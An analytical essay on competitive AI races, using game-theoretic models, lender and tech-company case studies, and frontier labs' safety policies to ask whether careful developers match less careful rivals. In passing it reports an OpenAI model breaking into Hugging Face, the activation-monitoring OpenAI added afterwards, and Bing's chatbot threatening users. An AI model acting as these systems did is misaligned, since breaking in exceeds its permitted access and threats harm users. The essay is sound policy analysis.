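Suppose two players compete, and the chance of catastrophe equals the looseness of the looser one, so if that player's looseness is 10%, the risk is 10%. Let *v* be the value a player puts on winning, as a fraction of its loss from a catastrophe. A "careful" player, with a *v* of 0.2, would accept at most a one-in-six chance of catastrophe to turn a certain defeat into a win. A "keen" player, with a *v* of 1, would accept up to a one-in-two chance.

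The decisiveness of the contest, *α*, determines how much an advantage in looseness matters. If the players choose levels of looseness *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability *x*^*α*/(*x*^*α* + *y*^*α*). A player twice as loose as its rival wins 67% of the time when *α* is 1 and 97% of the time when *α* is 5.

Now suppose that both players are at *x* and one of them loosens by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *αε*/4*x*. The prize is worth *v*, but only if there is no catastrophe, so the gain is (1 − *x*)*v* × *αε*/4*x*. The chance of catastrophe rises by *ε*, and a catastrophe costs the player 1 plus its even chance of the prize, so the loss is *ε*(1 + *v*/2). The two balance at

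*x* = *αv*/(4 + 2*v* + *αv*).

Below that level the keenest player gains by loosening, so this is the safest level that can hold.

| Keenest player's *v* | Decisiveness 1 | Decisiveness 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 45.5% |

Two careful players can hold the risk at 4.3%. If a keen player replaces one of them, both players end up at a risk of 14.3% or more. The careful player is then worse off than if nobody had developed the technology, because it would accept a risk of only about 9% for an even chance of the prize. But if it went back to 4.3% while its rival stayed at 14.3%, the risk would still be 14.3% and its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 23%.

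Competition causes all of this risk. A developer with no rival would win with the safest possible product. Two rivals cannot both stay at zero risk, because when both are very strict, loosening slightly gives a large advantage. For example, a player that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% accepts twice as much risk as a rival that stays at 0.1%.

The least cautious player can matter even more when the others are extremely careful. In Polborn's account, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the earth were above roughly three in a million. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", but the figure is useful for comparison. In the example with decisiveness 1, two players with Compton's limit could hold the risk below one in a million. If one of them would instead accept a 10% risk, the lowest risk they could hold would be 2.6%.

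A very decisive contest can produce the same result even if no player is keen to win. Polborn proves that if players value winning at all, a decisive enough contest has only one stable outcome, in which they remove every restriction. If doing so meant a 50% risk, two careful players would still do it once *α* reached 22. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

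The player that sets everyone's level of risk need not be greedy. It may sincerely believe that the world needs it to win. Suppose a careful player considers its rival's victory half as bad as a catastrophe. It then has more to gain by winning and less to lose from a catastrophe, so its effective *v* rises from 0.2 to 1.4. With decisiveness 1, the lowest level of risk that can hold rises from 4.3% to 17.1%.

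### The weakest link

Economists call this a weakest-link problem, after work by Jack Hirshleifer in 1983. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest section, so the builders match one another, and the builder with the least to gain from protection relative to the cost of building sets the height.

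Builders who are all alike can sustain the outcome that is best for the group, however many of them there are, because a builder who leaves a gap suffers from it too. Polborn's players have the same interest in avoiding a gap, but they also compete for a prize that goes more often to whoever leaves one. Two careful players would together be best off at zero risk, but they cannot sustain a risk level below 4.3%.

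Weakest-link problems usually have many stable outcomes, including very bad ones. If one builder builds nothing, the other's work is wasted, so it is stable for both to build nothing. Maximum looseness is always stable in Polborn's model because once a rival has removed every restriction, a player who holds back gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk. In the worked example, two careful players can get stuck at any level from 4.3% to the maximum because each expects the other to choose that level.

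Builders can avoid getting stuck at a low height by taking turns. The first builder knows that the next will match any height the next one finds worthwhile, so it has no reason to start lower. Varian shows that only the safest of the stable outcomes then remains, and Polborn makes the same point about risky technologies. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on ordinary shared goods in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their results strongly confirmed it when people moved in turn, but people who chose at the same time made only partial progress. Ordinary shared-goods problems offer no prize for contributing less, so these experiments don't test the part that Polborn added.

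When the players differ, taking turns can remove the worst outcomes and also let the careful player's preferences determine the level of risk for both. Suppose the keen player in the worked example chooses first, its rival sees the choice, and both choices are final. If the keen player chooses 4.3%, the careful one won't want to take more risk. If it chooses anything riskier, the careful one matches it, and the keen player has the same even chance of winning at a higher risk. The keen player therefore chooses 4.3%.

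That good result requires the first choice to be visible and final. AI developers can test one another's products, but they can go back on their promises, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### The number of competitors

Polborn finds that, as long as the keenest player's *v* is no more than 1, the safest stable level is worst with two competitors, and adding more leaves it the same or improves it. Most shared problems get worse with more competitors, because each one bears a smaller part of the harm it causes. Here, a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it harms, and with more competitors a small reduction in caution is less likely to decide whether a player wins.

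| Number of players | All careful | At least one keen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The condition on *v* is mild, since a player with a *v* above 1 would accept a more than 50% chance of catastrophe to win. For such players the worst number can be higher, and it is three when *v* is 4.

A bigger problem is that newcomers may be keener than the existing players. The keenest player stays the same as you read down the table, but adding one keen player to two careful ones raises the risk from 4.3% to 14.3%. It would then take 20 players in all to bring the risk back below 4.3%. Varian makes a similar point about ordinary weakest-link problems, where systems become less reliable as they gain members because a larger group is likely to include somebody who finds effort more burdensome.

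Polborn's result also depends on how the model treats safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and having more firms makes the race more dangerous.

### Whose product causes the catastrophe

In Polborn's model, a careful player matches its rival because everyone faces the same unknown threshold, so matching adds no risk. Assuming a shared threshold is reasonable if developers train their AI models in similar ways and a certain degree of independence would make any such model dangerous. The assumption fits poorly with accidents caused by a particular company's mistakes, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may have been.

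The players in the worked example behave very differently when this one assumption changes and decisiveness stays at 1. The first row below shows Polborn's case. In the second, each player's version can cause a catastrophe independently of the other's. In the third, only the winner's version can cause one, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What can cause the catastrophe | Looseness of two careful players | Careful player facing a keen one | Keen player | Total risk with a keen player |
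|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loosest version | 4.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Either version, independently | 4.3% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| The winner's version only | 7.7% | 11.2% | 16.1% | 14.1% |

When the risks are independent, the careful player doesn't match its keen rival's looser standards, because loosening its own now adds to the danger. It even becomes slightly stricter when its rival is keen, since a small loosening then does less for its chance of winning. The keen player still causes most of the risk everyone faces, but its rival no longer follows its standards.

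If only the winner's version matters, the careful player loosens from 7.7% to 11.2% when it faces a keen rival, but stays stricter than that rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also assumes that the winner's choice decides the outcome, and gives a country that races and wins an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Assuming that only the winner matters suits a race that ends when somebody builds the first overwhelmingly powerful system, but it fits less well when several companies have dangerous models in use at the same time.

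The total risk with a keen player is about the same in all three cases, so the assumption affects who behaves carefully much more than it affects how dangerous the race is. This may be true only of this example. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model, a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's.

### Costs and unequal ability

In Polborn's model, players can loosen their restrictions for free. In another version, pushing the technology further takes investment, and players who value winning much less than the keenest player may not go as far. In the worked example, the careful player stops matching the keenest one once each percentage point of looseness costs more than about 2% of what winning is worth to the careful player. This could matter in AI, because training a more powerful model is extremely expensive. But removing a filter or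 skipping a test saves money, which gives a careful developer one more reason to match a less careful rival.

The worked example also treats a perfectly safe product as worthless in the contest. Polborn's general model includes some looseness that carries no risk. If this safe amount were worth as much in the contest as another 10 percentage points of looseness, two careful players could hold the risk at zero, and a careful and a keen player could hold it at 5.7% instead of 14.3%. If safe AI products are already very useful, there may be much less pressure to loosen them than the original figures imply. But in a contest with decisiveness 5, the careful and the keen player would still reach a risk of 40%.

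Even a more capable careful player gains by matching its rival's looseness, because matching still adds no risk. If its technology is four times as strong at any given looseness, so that it wins 80% of the time when the two are equally loose, the common level falls only from 14.3% to 11.8%. It falls because the weaker player gains less from a small loosening.

A large lead matters more when a player's own choices add to the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about races between states, finds that a state far behind its rival holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance of winning, because it may be willing to cut corners on safety and the leader may then take more risk in response.

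### Commitment and observation

A careful player can also stay careful if it can commit to a level of risk. Suppose it commits to 4.3% in Polborn's original example and its keen rival knows this. The rival's best choice is then 10.7% instead of 14.3%, because it is already well ahead and gains less from each further increase in risk. The careful player wins only 29% of the time, but it is about as well off as if it had matched its rival, since the lower risk makes up for the smaller chance of winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals likewise slow only part of the way when one lab restrains itself.

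Players who cannot make binding commitments may still hold back if they can watch each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, and that knowledge improves steadily. The other firm can therefore catch up without adding risk, much as a stricter player can in Polborn's model.

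The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint isn't. If the danger is high, it is no longer stable for both firms to race at full speed, but it is stable for the leader to pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one could build a larger lead before the other noticed.

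*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, examines permanent stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances the technology past the point where the danger of another step outweighs the profit from extending its lead over a rival that has stopped. One firm may even stop well before the other. But if firms learn of a stop too slowly, the first to stop loses ground while its rival continues, and both firms may race until a disaster happens.

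The two firms in these papers are equally cautious, but in *Racing to Ruin* each may also suspect that the other would never stop. How much trust a firm needs before it will stop first depends on the danger. In one example, the danger of continuing is twice as large as the gain in profit, and news of a stop arrives instantly. A firm will then stop first if it sees at least a 5% chance that its rival would follow. If both firms see a lower chance than that, they keep racing, even if each would have stopped once it saw the other stop.

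## How careful developers have responded to less careful rivals

Polborn's model predicts that careful companies will match a less cautious rival whenever all competitors face the same danger threshold. But companies also drop precautions for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as reassuring test results or a safeguard that proves unworkable. Dropping a precaution counts as matching only if the company would have kept it had its rival been just as careful. Outsiders can't observe that, so they must rely on the company's stated reasons and what happened shortly before the change.

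Watching a rival can also change a company's view of the risk. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new kind of product is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have an 80% chance of causing visible harm within a year. If a rival sells the product for a year without harm, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 17%, and the company can reasonably relax. But if a dangerous product had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a year without one would leave the estimate at almost 50%. A rival's good record is therefore a poor reason to drop precautions against rare disasters.

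### A lender that matched as a matter of policy

Countrywide Financial, the largest US mortgage lender before the 2008 financial crisis, had a "matching strategy" that committed it to offering any product or lending standard available from at least one competitor, according to a 2009 US Securities and Exchange Commission complaint against three of its executives. Countrywide's competitors for this purpose included subprime lenders, which specialise in borrowers with poor credit.

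This policy could make Countrywide's lending standards looser than those of any single rival. If one competitor lends to people with tiny deposits and another to people with no proof of income, a lender that matches both takes on both risks. Standards also fall quickly when a single competitor can lower them. If each of ten lenders has an independent 10% chance of relaxing a particular rule in a given year, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

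According to the SEC, Countrywide's chief risk officer warned colleagues that if the company matched many different lenders, it would end up combining their loosest standards. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Countrywide executives had recognised by September 2004 that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but kept making them.

This is clearly matching, because a competitor's offer was enough to change Countrywide's rules, whatever the company thought of the risk. Countrywide also sold many of its loans to investors, who would bear much of the loss. The SEC's account remains an allegation, since chief executive Angelo Mozilo settled for $67.5 million in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing. By then Bank of America had bought the failing company.

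Wells Fargo refused to follow other lenders in offering mortgages whose balance could grow over time, and by its own account lost a few percentage points of market share. It survived the crisis and bought Wachovia, a bank that such loans had badly weakened. Wells Fargo wasn't careful about everything, and in 2018 it paid about $2.1 billion to settle claims that it had misrepresented the quality of other mortgages from that period. Still, a large lender could evidently refuse to match a rival's riskiest product and stay in business.

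### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google kept LaMDA from the general public, partly because chatbots make false and offensive statements that could damage the company's reputation. In December 2022, executives told staff that Google had to be more careful than a start-up.

Google's caution soon weakened. The New York Times reported that the company's management had declared a "code red". It later reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready.

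Google was probably matching OpenAI to some extent, since it decided to accept more risk within weeks of ChatGPT's success. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its mistakes, which gave Google a good reason to reconsider the danger to its reputation. The episode mostly concerned product risk, not catastrophic risk.

In February 2023, Microsoft took a risk to catch up with Google, which dominated internet search, rather than to copy a less careful competitor. It added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using technology from OpenAI, in which it had invested. When the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for another, Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the product available. In 2016, by contrast, it had withdrawn its Tay chatbot within a day after users taught it to post racist messages.

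Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. By the time it released Claude in March 2023, others had already started one, so that reason for waiting had largely disappeared.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards for models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

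For example, Anthropic required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. These include filters against misuse and enough security to stop most criminals from stealing the model. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or, for a security problem, delete its parameters. It also promised to pause training of any equally capable model until that model's security was good enough.

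Anthropic's safety promises always had an exception for rivals, which widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception to the company's 2023 policy. That policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world.

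Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### What version 3.0 made conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises three of the policy's four capability thresholds.

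| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
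| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Try new approaches to security, log and check all critical development work, test alignment, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that users, insiders and the AI itself won't cause a catastrophe |

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will try to advance its recommendations for the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The largest change is to security against theft by states. The 2025 policy required this security as a minimum before a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, but it is now only a recommendation for the industry.

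Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

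None of these promises requires a delay in the situation the least-cautious-competitor argument describes, where several developers are close together and one is careless. Rivals' caution triggers the promise only if every relevant rival is careful. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of containing the risk, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

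Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were less careful. It now starts with weaker promises and will go further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

### Whether version 3.0 was matching

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite besides the fear of falling behind. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous capability would produce clear evidence and persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the evidence fell in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also cited slow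 government action and said that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees it mainly as correcting a badly designed policy. He had pushed for the change for about a year. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, which put pressure on its staff to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky believes that protecting models from state-backed thieves within a couple of years would require a pause, potentially for years, or something almost as drastic. He thinks some companies just behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and the public would regard it as a false alarm.

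The timing makes a purely competitive explanation less convincing, because Anthropic's old promises were about to become more demanding whatever its rivals did. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Reaching that threshold would have required a written case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptably low, and version 3.0 no longer promises one. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, so it was probably not just trying to avoid the work of documenting risks.

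Version 3.0 was therefore not matching in the strict sense. Anthropic did not say it was copying a careless rival, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing safeguard. Anthropic did, however, give up a promise that might have stopped it from matching later. Competition still mattered, because a long pause would harm Anthropic much less if every developer had to pause too.

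In April, Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause even when its policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. Its training delay in November shows that this was more than a formality, although considering a pause is a much weaker commitment than promising one.

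### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's first, and both have tied their precautions to what other developers do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of danger if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The stated purpose of the last requirement is to avoid a race to the bottom.

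Staying slightly stricter than a careless rival can still be dangerous. Suppose the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has an independent 1% chance. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its own risk reached 9%, it would still be more careful than its rival, but the overall risk would rise from 10.9% to 18.1%. OpenAI has promised not to increase the overall risk, which should rule this out.

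That promise leaves OpenAI more room to relax its safeguards when the danger comes from misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected rival model, removing OpenAI's filter may add little risk. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger, however many other models could do the same. What rivals already allow is therefore a much stronger argument for relaxing filters against misuse than for relaxing precautions against a company's own accidents.

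Like Countrywide, OpenAI could end up with looser protections overall than any single rival. If one developer had weak protections against biological weapons and another had weak protections against cyberattacks, OpenAI could relax both sets of safeguards while remaining stricter than each rival in the area where that rival was weak.

OpenAI can also consider rivals without using this clause. The group that advises its leadership on safety weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much that comparison affected the decision.

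Google DeepMind's clause was broader than OpenAI's. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless other developers adopted them too. Anthropic's division between company plans and industry recommendations in 2026 was therefore not entirely new. Google DeepMind also warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise in that passage to confirm a rival's conduct, announce a change or stay more careful than the rival.

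OpenAI's clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced a rewrite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The company was still working on a framework to formalize this.

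### Whether companies can use one another as an excuse

Critics worry that each company can point to another to justify doing less. One developer might relax its safeguards because of a careless rival, and another might then cite that developer, with no company admitting that it started the decline. Williams and Freund fear a similar effect from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, since many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and could drop their own promises without adding its new reporting requirements. The Future of Life Institute found that the four best-rated companies had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This is consistent with the critics' worry, but it doesn't show that any of them acted because another had.

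How far standards could fall depends on the wording of the exception that lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 90, 80 and 50 out of 100. If the two stricter developers must stay above the least careful one, they can fall to about 51, and can go lower only if the developer at 50 lowers its safeguards further. Anthropic's 2025 exception had no such limit, so a company using it could have fallen below its rival, and another company could then have cited that to justify lowering its own safeguards.

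OpenAI's limit works only if people can compare safeguards, which companies often keep secret. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a standard, outsiders would struggle to check a claim that OpenAI was still more careful than a rival.

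Anthropic now requires itself to explain decisions that rely on comparisons with competitors. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk, it must describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and say how they affected its decision. It must also report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the report. These requirements would make it harder for Anthropic to match rivals quietly, but it still writes the report and decides what to redact from the public version.

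Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to prefer honesty about these limits to promises that Anthropic would not keep. They had already doubted that it would pause. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have attracted far more attention than a report admitting the danger. They argue that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals regardless of what rivals did, and that its own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

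Karnofsky replies that rigid promises can force a company to spend heavily on the wrong precautions, and that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy anyway. If he is right, version 3.0 reduced safety only a little, but voluntary policies also do little to stop developers from matching less careful rivals when precautions are expensive.

### Precautions that developers kept

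Developers have sometimes adopted demanding precautions without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous but could not show that it was. It expected the security standard alone to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. A company that matched the least careful developer would not have done this. Some competitors later added filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's.

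OpenAI became more careful in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the company's highest level of concern for cyberattacks. Both reasons concerned OpenAI's own models, so the company changed its view of the risk rather than responding to a rival's standards.

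Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest frontier training run and introduced monitoring that increases the computing power needed by about 20%. The system examines the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. If computing power were the only limit, a training run that would have taken 60 days would now take 72.

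OpenAI had not applied this monitoring to the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. So the company accepted the burden of monitoring only after an accident, when it also had its reputation to protect. A month later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after worrying test results, without waiting for an accident.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI has moved in the other direction. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is one likely explanation, but OpenAI had also automated more of its testing, which could make reviews faster without making them less careful. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know whether the shorter reviews missed problems that longer ones would have caught.

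The precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI kept required resources they could estimate, such as a share of their staff or computing power. The promise that Anthropic gave up could have stopped its development for an unknown length of time while its rivals continued. This pattern fits a weaker version of the fourth premise, in which competition makes careful developers very reluctant to accept a delay with no clear end but does not force them to match every lower standard.

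## What one developer's restraint or withdrawal achieves

Economists published several models in 2026 that help to test a claim developers often make to defend their pace: that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because their rivals would carry on. In most of these models, one developer's restraint does reduce the danger, but by much less than the same restraint by everyone.

### When one lab nearly stops

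Gan models three equal labs during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses how much to put into making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. If all three labs put half their computing power into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

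Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A slower lab also spends longer with dangerous AI systems in use, but in the main case the extra knowledge matters more.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. If none happens, each lab keeps some value of its own, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals who finish together has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

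Gan measures the total danger as a hazard *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, and each lab contributes a third of it. A lab deciding alone will accept another month of delay only if the delay cuts *H* by about 0.028, mostly because waiting lowers its chance of winning the prize. Labs deciding together would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.0025, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all go.

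The table shows what happens if one lab cuts its research and the other two respond as they like. The chances of winning the prize follow from Gan's formulas.

| Restrained lab's research | Each rival's research | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 15% | 65% | 40% |
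| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the pace that the labs would choose together. A lab that adopts this pace alone achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from removing the lab's own share of the danger. Even if its rivals did not slow down at all, the risk would fall to about 61%. The rivals do slow down, finishing in about 20 months instead of 18, but this lowers the risk by only another four percentage points.

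In Gan's model, one lab's restraint meaningfully reduces the risk, but the lab loses by it. By Gan's formulas, nearly stopping lowers the lab's expected payoff by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles because the race is safer and the prize is easier to win. A lab that instead cuts its research from 50% to 10% loses at most a few percent of its expected payoff and still lowers the risk by seven percentage points.

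Rivals could also respond by speeding up. When one lab drops out, each of the others has about a 50% chance of the prize. Each then has more to lose from a catastrophe, but each month gained also improves its chances more. The first effect is slightly stronger in Gan's main case. If the prize were worth less than roughly what each lab keeps anyway, the second would be stronger and the remaining labs would race harder.

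### How much depends on the inputs

These percentages illustrate how the race works and are not forecasts. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the importance of arriving early at a level that would lead the labs to spend half their computing power on research.

Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25%. Labs deciding together would then cut research to 0.72% and the risk to 3.8%. If one lab made the same cut alone and its rivals didn't respond, the risk would fall to about 19%. That reduction is a little under a third of what the labs would achieve together.

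The assumed race stops making sense if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because labs would then spend more than half their computing power on research even if arriving early did not improve their chance of winning the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5–10%, although those estimates did not assume a full-speed takeoff.

The common rule looks so effective partly because it is extreme, stretching the takeoff to 69 months. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year lowers the risk only to 47%. One lab that nearly stopped would therefore lower the risk by almost two-thirds as much as that milder rule. Labs would also need a way to enforce either rule, since each lab would gain by secretly speeding up again.

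### Firms that would stop if the other did

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Hassabis replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and study what happens when two firms both want to stop but doubt each other.

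A firm that stops cannot resume, its rival learns of the stop only after a delay, and either firm might be the kind that never stops. A disaster could ruin both firms as long as either is still advancing. Once both have stopped, they keep earning profits safely.

The firms can avoid disaster in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out.

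In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. Taking that unit as a year, a firm can expect about 10 years' worth of its current profit if both firms stop at once, 1.2 years' worth if both race to the end, and 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does. A firm loses little by stopping alone compared with what it gains if its rival stops too, so it may be willing to stop even if it thinks its rival probably never will. The table shows how likely a firm must think its rival is to be willing to stop before it will take that chance.

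| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| None | 100% | 5% |

With a four-year delay, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. Below 7%, the firms always race until disaster. Between 7% and 30%, they may stop together, but racing forever is also stable because neither will stop first. Above 30%, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival would otherwise keep going, which makes an endless race less likely. At 50%, two willing firms race forever at most 19% of the time.

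Shortening the delay before firms learn whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose each of two firms thinks there is a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. With a four-year delay, they can stop together. With a one-year delay, they always race, because each would lose so little by waiting for proof that neither will stop on the agreed date without it. With a six-month delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough.

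If one firm will never stop, disaster comes sooner or later, and no amount of trust or restraint by the other firm helps. If each firm independently has a 50% chance of being willing to stop, there is only a 25% chance that both are.

### Temporary slowdowns and hidden progress

A company that pauses can usually start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow for this, which makes restraint much less risky to try. In one of their examples, the leader slows to the speed at which safety knowledge is improving, while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader can resume, having lost about 1.5% of its expected profit.

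The paper's formulas imply that the leader's expected profit would rise by about 7% if it slowed down and its rival reciprocated. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17% chance of reciprocation. When the danger is high enough, a short slowdown is worthwhile even if the rival is certain to keep racing, because the time spent in safety is worth more than the lost lead.

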